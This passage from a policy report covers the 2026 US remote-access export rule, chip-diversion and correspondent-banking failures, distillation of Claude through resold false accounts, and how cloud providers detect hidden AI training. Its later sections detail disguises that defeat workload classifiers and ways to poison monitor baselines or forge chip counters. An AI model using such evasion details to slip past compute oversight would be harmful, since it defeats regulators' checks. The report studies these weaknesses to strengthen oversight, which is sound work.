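
Before the rule took effect, Nvidia warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, Morales (2026) reported on 17 November in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

On 24 November the United States added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that officials suspected of diverting chips to China, and six related companies to its trade blacklist. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that Malaysia's trade ministry had the country's investment authority tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven. The ministry said that Malaysia would not let itself become a channel for evading export controls. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that on 13 November, before the rule appeared, the ministry said it was working with Singapore and the United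 States and checking whether imported chips had later left the country. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips leaving the country.

Singapore was also investigating Megaspeed, in a case it had opened in 2025. On 12 November its authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts. Correspondent banks benefit from supervisors who share information across borders. If the two governments struggled to share information about a company both were investigating, a private data centre operator is unlikely to get much help from either.

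The Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had ordered a halt to deliveries of its servers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. Nvidia declined to comment, but the New York Times independently reported the halt, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). People familiar with the matter said the length of the halt would depend on how Nvidia and its partners decided to comply.

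The Financial Times also reported on Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that had planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance. Some of the bankers who had agreed to finance the project stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). An executive at another cloud provider complained that, with the 90 days running out, there was "no guidance on execution" and nobody knew how to apply for a licence.

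Nanos and colleagues, citing other reports, wrote on 4 December that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that companies had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is less than 1 per cent of the $1.57 trillion in compute contracts that AIStockWire counts worldwide. But most of those contracts belong to two American developers, and a loss of this size could seriously damage smaller cloud companies. Much of the delayed business could go ahead if the bureau grants licences quickly.

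### What the rule required and what companies added

Only some of this was de-risking, and the best-known decision may have been mostly compliance.

| Decision | What the rule required | What went beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia halts servers to four countries | A licence, unless the buyer is American and the supplier reports | Holding back exempt orders, if the halt includes any |
| Banks stop credit to Aolani | Nothing from the banks directly | A judgement about one project with a Chinese customer |
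| Operators offer chips for resale | A licence by 17 February to keep serving large Chinese customers | Giving up the business without waiting for a licence |
| Nvidia plans location checks | Due diligence on customers | Apparently the whole measure |
| Malaysia tells data centres to drop seven companies | Nothing: these companies are on a separate blacklist | A government instruction, not a company's choice |

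From 19 November, Dell could not lawfully send a new shipment of advanced servers to a Malaysian-owned company without a licence, so the law required Dell to stop those shipments. The halt would go beyond what the law required if it included buyers with American parent companies, or qualifying shipments already on their way on 19 November, which the rule allows to be completed until 21 December. The reports do not separate these groups.

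Brazil is subject to the same licence requirement but does not appear in the reports of the halt. Nvidia may have had few Brazilian orders to stop, or the newspapers may have concentrated on Asia. But the four countries are the ones that Chinese developers have favoured for renting chips, so Nvidia may have been responding to the risk of diversion, or to political attention, as much as to the list in the rule.

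The halt could be costly for Nvidia, which booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, although TechSpot notes that this includes some sales to Taiwan and China. Under the earlier formula for keeping or dropping a customer, a company would keep business on that scale and pay for better vetting. But the halt probably cost Nvidia less than the figure suggests, because customers elsewhere were waiting for the same chips and a pause does not mean leaving the region permanently. A cloud provider with an empty building in Johor has no comparable way to limit its losses.

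Aolani's bankers had a specific reason to stop lending. If the project went over the limit, it could not lawfully supply ByteDance without a licence, and a lender would ask how Aolani would repay the loan if the bureau refused the licence. This looks like an assessment of one borrower. It would be de-risking if the same banks also refused a Malaysian company that served only local hospitals.

Some banks seem to make that distinction. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that capital had "become more selective" without leaving the market, and that projects were in trouble if they relied heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply. Industry sources also thought that data centres with established customers and a wider range of services, including social media and online shopping, would suffer less. These opinions come from people with a stake in the market, but they describe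 the kind of case-by-case judgement that FATF wants from banks.

Selling chips early is harder to explain as compliance. An operator with a Chinese tenant had three months to apply for a licence, and could also have cut the tenant back to four racks. It may have concluded that the bureau was unlikely to approve a licence, or that a buyer would pay more in November than in February. The sale itself may also need a licence, because the rule covers transfers within the five countries.

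Judging by the rule's published duties, Nvidia's location checks are its own addition. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company would apply them to specialist cloud firms outside the United States, but had given no starting date. The checks would locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. They could show that a server had moved from Johor to Shenzhen, but not that a developer in Shenzhen was renting a server still in Johor, the practice the remote access rule addresses.

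### Other causes of the slowdown

On 13 November, three days before the rule's release, Teoh cited banking executives who said banks had already held up about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia. The executives expected delays of up to six months, until the US government made its intentions clear.

The rule could still be responsible, because people knew that something like it was coming. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that officials were completing a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centres abroad. A bank that expects a licence requirement next month has good reason to delay a loan this month. If banks did this, comparing lending before and after 19 November would understate the rule's effect, since part of it came earlier.

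But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the same week over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and investors began to ask which Malaysian companies did business with Megaspeed. YTL Power, whose parent group is one of Nvidia's cloud partners in Malaysia, lost an eighth of its market value between 10 and 13 November. An investment banker told Teoh that no one would lend to a company once the United States had opened an investigation into it. Fear of an investigation could therefore have frozen loans even without the Commerce rule.

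The halt in shipments has a similar problem. Reports of it appeared two days after the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and three days after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, when Congress was scrutinizing the company closely. Nvidia had also already begun to limit its partners' Chinese business, as Downing described a week before the rule came out. An unusually cautious Nvidia might have paused the server shipments for any of these reasons.

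Some of the projects that people now blame the rule for cancelling would probably not have gone ahead anyway. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity companies had signed for in South-East Asia might never appear because of the rule. But he also said that operators sometimes reserve far more electricity than they need, to fix the price, and accept a penalty if they don't use it.

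The remote access rule came during a scandal and after months of rumours, so a simple before-and-after study would be less convincing than the one Collin and colleagues made of FATF's greylist. Researchers will need comparisons within the region. The most useful would be between Malaysian operators with and without Chinese customers, which all face the same licence requirement and the same nervous banks. If operators without Chinese customers lost finance and server deliveries as often as those with them, that would be good evidence of de-risking.

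A narrower comparison would be between Chinese customers above and below the limit. A start-up from Shenzhen that rents two racks in Johor is well below it. If operators keep such customers and apply for licences only for the large ones, they are judging customers much as intended. If the small customers have also lost their racks by the time the 90 days end in February, the operators will have decided that vetting a Chinese company is not worth the effort.

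According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis predicts that Chinese developers may move their training back to China and use foreign data centres mainly to run finished models. That would be hard because the leading Chinese laboratories still rely heavily on Nvidia's chips for the early stages of training. To the extent they succeed, the United States will have denied them some compute, but it will also have moved their largest training runs to places where no foreign provider can check the customer or cut it off.

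## Cases where vetting missed the real customer

To obey the remote access rule, a data centre has to find out who is really behind each customer. Banks have had this duty for decades and have sometimes failed at it on an enormous scale. Chip sellers and AI developers now have documented failures too.

An intermediary can fail to learn who owns a customer, whom the customer resells to, or what the customer wants the service for. It can also learn enough to be concerned but do too little about it.

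| Case | Steps that failed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Danske Bank's Estonian branch, 2007–15 | Follow-up, after false answers about the branch's customers and controls | Staff at a correspondent bank, then a Danske employee |
| Megaspeed, 2023–26 | Ownership and follow-up, and probably resale | US investigators, then journalists |
| False Claude accounts, made public in February 2026 | Ownership, resale and stated purpose | The developer's own monitoring |

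### Danske's Estonian branch and its correspondents

The Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, did much of its business with customers who lived outside Estonia, and it relied on correspondent banks to make their dollar payments. Between 2007 and 2015 Deutsche Bank cleared more than $267 billion for the branch in 1,638,844 transactions, according to a New York regulator's order quoted in OCCRP's *Deutsche Bank Fined for Dealings with Epstein and Money Laundering Banks*. At least $150 billion of that came from Russia and other former Soviet states.

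Deutsche could have seen that something was odd without knowing the branch's customers. The total averages about $33 billion a year, more than Estonia's whole economy produced in any of those years. But the branch looked safe on paper because it was in the European Union and belonged to a large, supervised bank.

Deutsche's own staff recognised the danger and raised the branch's risk rating to nine and then, in 2010, to ten, the highest level, according to BloombergQuint's *Danske, Deutsche Ignored Estonia Risks in Lucrative Setup* (2020). Also in 2010, law enforcement began investigating suspicious payments at the branch. In September 2014 a senior compliance director recommended closing the account if the situation got worse. Deutsche stopped serving the branch in October 2015, according to Willkie's *Deutsche Bank announces end of German money laundering investigation* (2020).

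The delay was partly for commercial reasons. The order said Deutsche worried that dropping the branch might damage its wider relationship with Danske. The earlier formula for keeping or dropping a customer predicts this, because under it a provider keeps its most valuable customers almost regardless of risk. A commentary published by NYU says that in major enforcement cases, senior managers are often found to have overruled experienced compliance staff.

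JPMorgan stopped clearing dollars for the branch in 2013, but Deutsche Bank and Bank of America continued until 2015. Leaving protected JPMorgan but did not stop the money, since the branch could send its payments through the remaining correspondents.

Late in 2013 Howard Wilkinson, who ran Danske Bank's trading business in the Baltic states, warned the bank's executives about its Estonian branch. He had looked up one of the branch's customers, a British company, and found that it had filed false accounts with the British company register. The public learned the scale of the problem only in 2017 and 2018, from newspapers and an inquiry that Danske commissioned.

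In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty in the United States to defrauding American banks by misleading them about the branch's customers and controls. The banks had asked about both and received false answers, but they cannot explain why Deutsche kept the account for five years after giving it the worst possible rating.

Bloomberg Law's *Danske, Deutsche Ignored Estonia Risks in Lucrative Setup* (2020) reports that New York's regulator fined Deutsche $150 million in July 2020. The fine also covered Deutsche's dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and with FBME, a bank that operated mainly in Cyprus, so it is unclear how much was for Danske. The regulator's head said Deutsche had failed to monitor customers "that the bank itself deemed to be high risk" (Los Angeles Times (2020)). German prosecutors investigated whether Deutsche had helped launder money for customers of Danske's Estonian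 branch, and closed the case in October 2020 for lack of evidence. But Deutsche paid 13.5 million euros for filing suspicious activity reports late.

By the time the US Treasury ordered American banks to stop dealing with FBME, Deutsche Bank was FBME's last major Western correspondent. The other banks' departures could have been a warning, but correspondents also leave for reasons other than misconduct. Some Pacific islands have only one left because they are small.

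The fine came ten years after Deutsche gave the branch its worst rating, too late to influence the managers who kept the account open. Earlier penalties hadn't prevented the failure either. Bloomberg Law's *AML Groundhog Day Again* (2020) reports that regulators had been finding the same weakness in Deutsche's checks on correspondent accounts for 15 years. Deutsche later admitted to "historic tardiness" in carrying out older orders, in a statement reproduced in FX News Group's *Federal Reserve Board announces two enforcement actions against Deutsche Bank*. Similarly, the Nordic bank Nordea agreed in 2024 to pay New York $35 million over failings that included poor checks on its correspondent relationships, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2024).

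### Megaspeed and its suppliers

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that the United States blacklisted in November 2026, bought Nvidia chips and installed them in data centres across South-East Asia. American investigators suspect it of sending some to China, which would be illegal without a licence. Journalists have also reported that it rented chips located outside China to Chinese companies, which was legal until the remote access rule. The evidence for renting is much stronger than the public evidence for smuggling.

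#### Nvidia's checks

Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed as a prospective customer in about 2023. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026), a congressional aide said Megaspeed had no reported revenue at the time and that its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company only days earlier. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, confirmed in an interview on 2 December 2026 that the review "did not find any red flags".

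A lack of revenue is weak evidence of smuggling by itself. Suppose 100 new cloud companies apply to buy chips, two of them plan to smuggle, and half of the honest ones have no revenue yet. Even if both smugglers lack revenue, only two of the 51 companies without revenue are dishonest. A sudden transfer of ownership to a company with no visible business is rarer and more informative. FATF's standard would have required a correspondent bank to identify the people behind the new owner before opening an account.

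Megaspeed's ownership also mattered legally, because chips for a company with a Chinese parent already needed a licence. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to link Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment through a complex network of companies. Past investment does not prove that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent when it bought the chips.

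The US government noticed first. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

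Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres and found no evidence of diversion. Some equipment was still in boxes, and Nvidia stopped sales when Megaspeed seemed unwilling to have some of the boxes opened (IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026)). Teter said Nvidia did not tell the US government that it had stopped sales.

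Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding from Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through other hardware companies was 50,000 too low. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed equipment.

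Nvidia says its ban has been in force since June 2025 and that Commerce has since let it send parts and replacements to Megaspeed. It also says it asked the government whether it had to cut Megaspeed off, and the government said no. If so, the investigators did not follow up firmly either.

#### Matching an order to a customer

Megaspeed's internal records suggest how the later chips may have arrived and who they may have been for. Reuters reviewed 110 entries describing about $13.3 billion of contracts, deposits and loans, some of which overlap (The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026)). In July 2025, the month after Nvidia's ban, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix recorded an $804 million order for 249 GB300 computing modules. The seller was Aivres Systems, a Californian company with ownership links to Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese server maker.

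The records repeatedly list Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, as a customer. One of its listed deals adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, due by 28 February 2026. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second.

44,820 ÷ 249 = 180 petaflops per module

One rack of 72 GB300 chips should deliver that much. Each chip has a TPP of about 40,000, which is about 2.5 petaflops at 16 bits, so 72 chips deliver about 180 petaflops. The 249 racks would hold 17,928 chips, slightly more than the minimum of 17,544 in the Malaysian trade records. The order, the import and the agreement therefore look like three stages of one deal.

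If they are, the chips passed from Nvidia to Aivres and then to Speedmatrix, and their computing power was meant for a company owned by Alibaba. Nvidia could have examined Aivres thoroughly without learning about Alibaba. This is a nested relationship on a very large scale. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, the racks could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about nine weeks.

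The match does not prove that Alibaba used the chips. Reuters could not establish which transactions went through, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the licences that some deals may have needed. The New York Times also reported that Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*. Alibaba called that report "groundless".

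#### What nobody has proved

Less evidence supports the allegation that chips went to China. Companies linked to Alice Huang's family and associates listed up to $270 million of AI servers in China as security for loans or leases, according to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026). The records do not show that the servers contained banned chips, or how they entered the country.

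Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed because of a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Commerce did not state in its rule that any diversion occurred. No one had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, and investigations there continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

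Megaspeed says it operates lawfully, complies with American export controls and parted with Alice Huang in August 2025 (The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)). It has also hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full count by serial number, checked against suppliers' records, could show whether any chips are missing, but it would not show who had been renting the rest.

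### Malaysia's missing records

Malaysia hosts many of the data centres involved, but its officials could not have listed the owners of the chips inside them. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that "we don't even know who are importing these chips" and asked the United States for a list (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)).

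The gap follows from Malaysian law. Companies need a permit to send advanced American chips out of the country but not to bring them in, the trade ministry explained in AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Customs officers who don't know how many chips a company brought in cannot tell whether some have since disappeared. The ministry also denied ever clearing Megaspeed. It said officials' visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine monitoring, not an endorsement.

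Some records exist, since Bloomberg found Megaspeed's imports in Malaysian trade data. But a customs record identifies the importer, which may be a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to Cheong and Liang (2026) in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. An American list might also be incomplete, if Nvidia's own count for a single customer was short by 50,000 chips.

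Malaysian police had been investigating since April 2025 whether smugglers were using the country as a transit point or working through local proxy companies (The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026)). They began after American allegations, whereas a bank supervisor normally has at least a register of the banks it licenses to start from.

### False accounts and resold access to Claude

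Companies can also hide behind resellers when they use a model without renting any chips. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 false accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, including over 13 million by MiniMax and about 150,000 by DeepSeek.

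Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One reseller controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Some accounts were on other companies' cloud platforms, where Anthropic shared responsibility for checking them.

Despite vetting, Anthropic did not know who was behind the accounts, that their holders were reselling access, or that the answers would train a rival model. Watching each account separately would not have helped much, because accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which an ordinary programmer might reach in a few weeks.

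Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, many of which sent nearly identical requests or shared payment details and timing. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms and confirmed some of the findings. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. That was far quicker than Deutsche's exit from Estonia, but closing accounts achieved little by itself because the resellers opened new ones.

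Anthropic competes with the three laboratories and used the episode to argue for export controls, so it had an interest in the conclusion. It says it traced some accounts to particular researchers, which would be strong evidence, but it did not publish the records. The totals also leave out any campaign it failed to detect.

Anthropic has since tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters had exploited these routes most often. Honest students and small companies will also face more checks. Anthropic now shares warning signs with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities, which could expose a reseller that spreads its accounts across several companies.

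### What failures on record cannot show

When a reseller gives up because a provider asks who owns it, nobody brings a case or writes a news story about it, and the provider may record only an abandoned application. The cases in this section therefore cannot show what share of dishonest customers gets through. Deutsche may have turned away many banks as bad as Danske's branch, and Nvidia may have turned away many companies that meant to smuggle chips.

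Undetected failures are missing from the record too. Regulators also find some kinds of failure easier to punish than others. Deutsche's staff wrote down their risk ratings and recommendations, so investigators could show that the bank knew about the risk and kept the relationship anyway. A correspondent that rated the branch as safe and never looked again would have left much less evidence. Enforcement records therefore probably overstate how often banks fail to act on risks they know about, compared with how often they miss the risks altogether.

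Random audits would give a better estimate of how often vetting fails. A regulator could take a random sample of customers that providers had already accepted, trace their owners and users in full, and count how many the providers had misjudged. It could also submit test applications from invented companies to see which providers asked the right questions. Unlike a list of scandals, both methods would include cases where vetting worked.

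### Ownership registers and licensed resellers

A register of beneficial owners that suppliers could consult would have helped most when Nvidia first reviewed Megaspeed. If the new owner had no entry, or one that didn't match what Megaspeed said, Nvidia would have had a specific question to ask. But companies can put false information on a register, as Wilkinson discovered. He noticed only because he compared the filing with what he knew about the customer from the bank.

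Alibaba's reported role would not have appeared on such a register. According to the records Reuters reviewed, Apex was a customer of Megaspeed, and two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits from Apex totalling $3.64 billion. A customer that deposits that much can have great influence over a supplier without owning any shares. A register would also need to cover large lenders and depositors, or suppliers would have to ask about them separately.

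Licensing resellers of compute would give cloud providers a supervisor, which they now lack. A license could require a reseller to record its customers, submit to inspections and disclose who else resells its service. Malaysia has suggested a simpler measure, a public registry to track chip shipments. Even with that, customs officers would know how many chips should still be in each building. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said Malaysia will not accept conditions that keep Chinese companies from investing there, so he seems more likely to support a registry than a ban.

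A licence would also help honest companies. A small operator in Johor could show it to a nervous bank or chip seller, which would make the operator cheaper to vet and less likely to lose service because of its location. But Danske still deceived its correspondent banks, although it was licensed and its Estonian branch had supervisors. Anthropic's resellers posed as ordinary users and would not have applied for a licence. Licensing also doesn't help much when the seller's own people are involved. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people tied to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. One has pleaded guilty.

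Neither measure would have made Deutsche act on its own rating or made Nvidia report its ban. Governments could address this by requiring suppliers to tell the authorities when they refuse a customer over a failed inspection or doubtful ownership. Egan and Heim's scheme would do part of this by having providers keep records of the large customers they turn away. If Commerce had received such a report in June 2025, it could have warned every server seller before Speedmatrix placed its order in July.

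If refusals were shared more widely, most suppliers would probably drop any customer that Nvidia had dropped, and a company that Nvidia had misjudged could lose its whole business without a hearing. Banks know this risk well. Reporting refusals only to a regulator, which could investigate before warning anyone else, would reduce the risk. This would work only if the regulator acted quickly, and Commerce took about two years to blacklist Megaspeed after opening its investigation.

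## What a provider can see of a customer's computing

A cloud provider can know exactly who its customer is without knowing what the customer is doing with the chips. To find out, it has to determine how much compute the customer has used, what kind of work it did, which model it trained or ran, and for what purpose, each of which is harder to determine than the one before. Bills show how much compute was used. Experiments in 2026 showed that classifiers can usually recognise training, often even when someone tries to hide it. Identifying the model normally requires the customer's help, and judging the purpose normally requires reading the customer's data.

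### What the provider already records

Providers collect a lot of technical information to bill customers and keep their own machines working. Heim and colleagues surveyed what information large and small providers hold and how easily a customer could distort it.

| Information | Who has it | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Every provider, for billing | Hardly at all |
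| Power draw, traffic between machines | Every provider, for maintenance | Yes, but probably at the cost of slower work |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers | Yes, but probably at the cost of slower work |
| Code, training data, model settings | Normally only the customer | The provider has nothing to check |

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100 chips on one fast network and keeps them busy for six weeks. The provider bills the customer for about 20 million chip-hours. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, that is roughly 2.9 × 10^25 operations. If the customer used them all to train one model, the model passed the European Union's threshold of 10^25. It can't have reached 10^26 with 16-bit operations, which would take at least 28 million chip-hours even at full efficiency.

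A job's large size is a useful hint that it is training. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates size a poor test for checking a treaty, because whoever controls a whole data centre can break one large job into many that look small. A popular chatbot may also need thousands of chips just to answer its users. The provider needs workload classification to distinguish this use from training.

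### How training differs from running a model

Training repeats three steps. The model makes a prediction from a piece of data (the forward pass), the software works backwards to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and then the software adjusts the parameters (the update). A model answering a user does only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it.

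The update also shows up in the chip's power draw, which drops briefly because the chip spends most of the update moving numbers in and out of memory. When many chips train one model together, they also exchange results in regular patterns.

To build a classifier, researchers record many jobs of known types, let software learn which patterns go with training, and test it on recordings it has not seen. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers built on data from MIT's Supercloud computing system identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. As of April 2026, according to the paper, nobody had systematically tested such classifiers on people trying to fool them, but the first such test came two months later.

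### Customers who hide their training

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from nine readings Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data centre chip. The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time, catching 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagging 3.06 per cent of other work. It also worked almost perfectly on chip models it had not learned from, which matters because providers keep buying new ones.

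Over five rounds, the researchers then invented 20 families of disguise, tested each on the classifier, and trained the classifier on the results. A classifier trained only on ordinary work caught as little as 6 per cent of some kinds of disguised training. Once it had been trained on a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. New disguises are a harder and more realistic test, because a real customer would not supply examples in advance. The classifier caught an average of 95.2 per cent of training hidden in ways it had not been trained on, excluding disguises designed with inside knowledge of the classifier. For those, detection fell to between 43 and 87 per cent.

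Jobs spread over several chips were much harder to hide. The classifier recognised at least 99.6 per cent of them, even when its training data did not include the disguise. This is encouraging for oversight of frontier models, which nobody can train on one chip. But the largest machines in the study had eight chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands of times as many.

The study also doesn't list reinforcement learning among its kinds of training, though developers now devote a lot of compute to it. In this stage, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. Much of this work looks like ordinary use of a model, so a classifier that has learned mainly from older kinds of training might misjudge it.

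Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested four ways of disguising a workload on a single H200 chip and found that they cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. If the same losses applied to a frontier run, the 70 million chip-hours calculated earlier would rise to between 97 million and 228 million, and the bill from $140 million to between $195 million and $456 million. A customer who hides what kind of work it is doing therefore makes the amount of computing it uses more noticeable.

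### When the provider is the one to check

Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on genuine readings. A customer who controls only its own programs cannot easily change what the provider's system records. But a provider that trains its own models, or a reseller that controls the machines, could send a regulator false readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the H100 has no tamper-evident log of its use, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge its counters.

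Gargiulo and Kulp avoided using the chip's own counters by clamping a probe around its power cables. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. It detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of the four disguises, even with no earlier examples of the disguise being tested. The fourth reduced detection to between 48 and 88 per cent. The researchers then added a rule to detect the brief drop in power during an update, which raised detection to at least 98 per cent. They designed the rule for that disguise, so a new disguise designed by someone else would be a better test.

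Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach and trained a classifier only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the periods of forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. When the operator alternated forbidden training with permitted work, the classifier detected all 188 episodes of forbidden training, typically within three seconds.

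The weak point is the recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor's baseline will include training, and the monitor can later fail to flag it. An inspector would have to supervise the recording closely. The probes also need physical access to the chips, and probably a permanent presence on site, so they suit a treaty or a licensed data centre better than everyday commercial checks.

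Monfared and colleagues suggest a method that needs neither trustworthy counters nor a probe. An outsider sends the chip a fresh calculation and times the answer, which should come late if the chip is busy with something else. The researchers present this as a rough indicator. It can suggest that a chip is busy, but not what the chip is doing.

### A thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose ten of a provider's 100,000 accounts hide a forbidden training run, and a test correctly classifies 99 per cent of both honest and dishonest accounts. It would flag about 1,000 honest accounts and about ten dishonest ones.

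False alarms: 99,990 × 1% ≈ 1,000

True alarms: 10 × 99% ≈ 10

Only about one in 100 flagged accounts is hiding anything. At the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, the provider would get about 3,060 false alarms for the same ten correct ones.

The provider can do much better by checking customers' bills before their power readings. If only 100 accounts have used enough compute to matter, and all ten dishonest ones are among them, the same classifier raises about three false alarms and ten true ones, which a small team could investigate in full. This is the best technical argument for Egan and Heim's compute threshold. The argument fails if the dishonest customers have split their work among many accounts or providers. Rahman and Tajdari note that catching such splitting depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own machines.

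Continuous monitoring would produce many false alarms, because the 3.06 per cent error rate applies to each half-minute of readings. A customer who ran one chip for a month would produce 86,400 half-minutes of readings, of which about 2,600 would wrongly look like training. The provider would have to judge the pattern over days or weeks, but that would not protect an honest customer whose unusual software sets off the alarm every time. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is very good for one chip. Across 100,000 monitored chips, the same rate would mean about 11,000 alarms an hour, unless the inspector combined the readings before deciding what counted as an alarm.

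Banks have the same problem with payments, but a bank knows the sender, recipient and amount of any payment it flags. A cloud provider that flags a workload has a power trace, which doesn't show what the workload is for. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could ask the customer for an explanation or evidence, as banks do. Providers would have time to ask, since a large training run lasts for weeks.

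A provider should ask a customer about a suspicious workload before stopping it. The customer may be innocent, and interrupting one that rents 25,000 chips at two dollars an hour each wastes 50,000 dollars of compute an hour. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability, so its user can choose how sure to be before raising an alarm. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a provider, which would not want to bother legitimate customers. If providers choose the threshold, they will probably catch less than a regulator would like.

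### Why use is harder to judge than training

A training run, unlike the use of a trained model, has one customer, a beginning and an end, and a total amount of computing that a regulator can compare with a threshold. The chips at Abilene that summarise a contract for an insurance clerk may at the same moment be helping someone else break into a computer, and their power draw would not reveal the difference. A provider could correctly classify both jobs as running a model without learning that one of them was helping with a break-in.

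There is also no obvious amount of use that should cause concern. *Beyond Training* notes that the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in the revoked American order apply only to training. In its example, a capability that would normally take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model did much more computing each time somebody used it. That smaller training run would fall below every frontier threshold and, on the earlier assumptions, would take about 700,000 chip-hours and cost $1.4 million.

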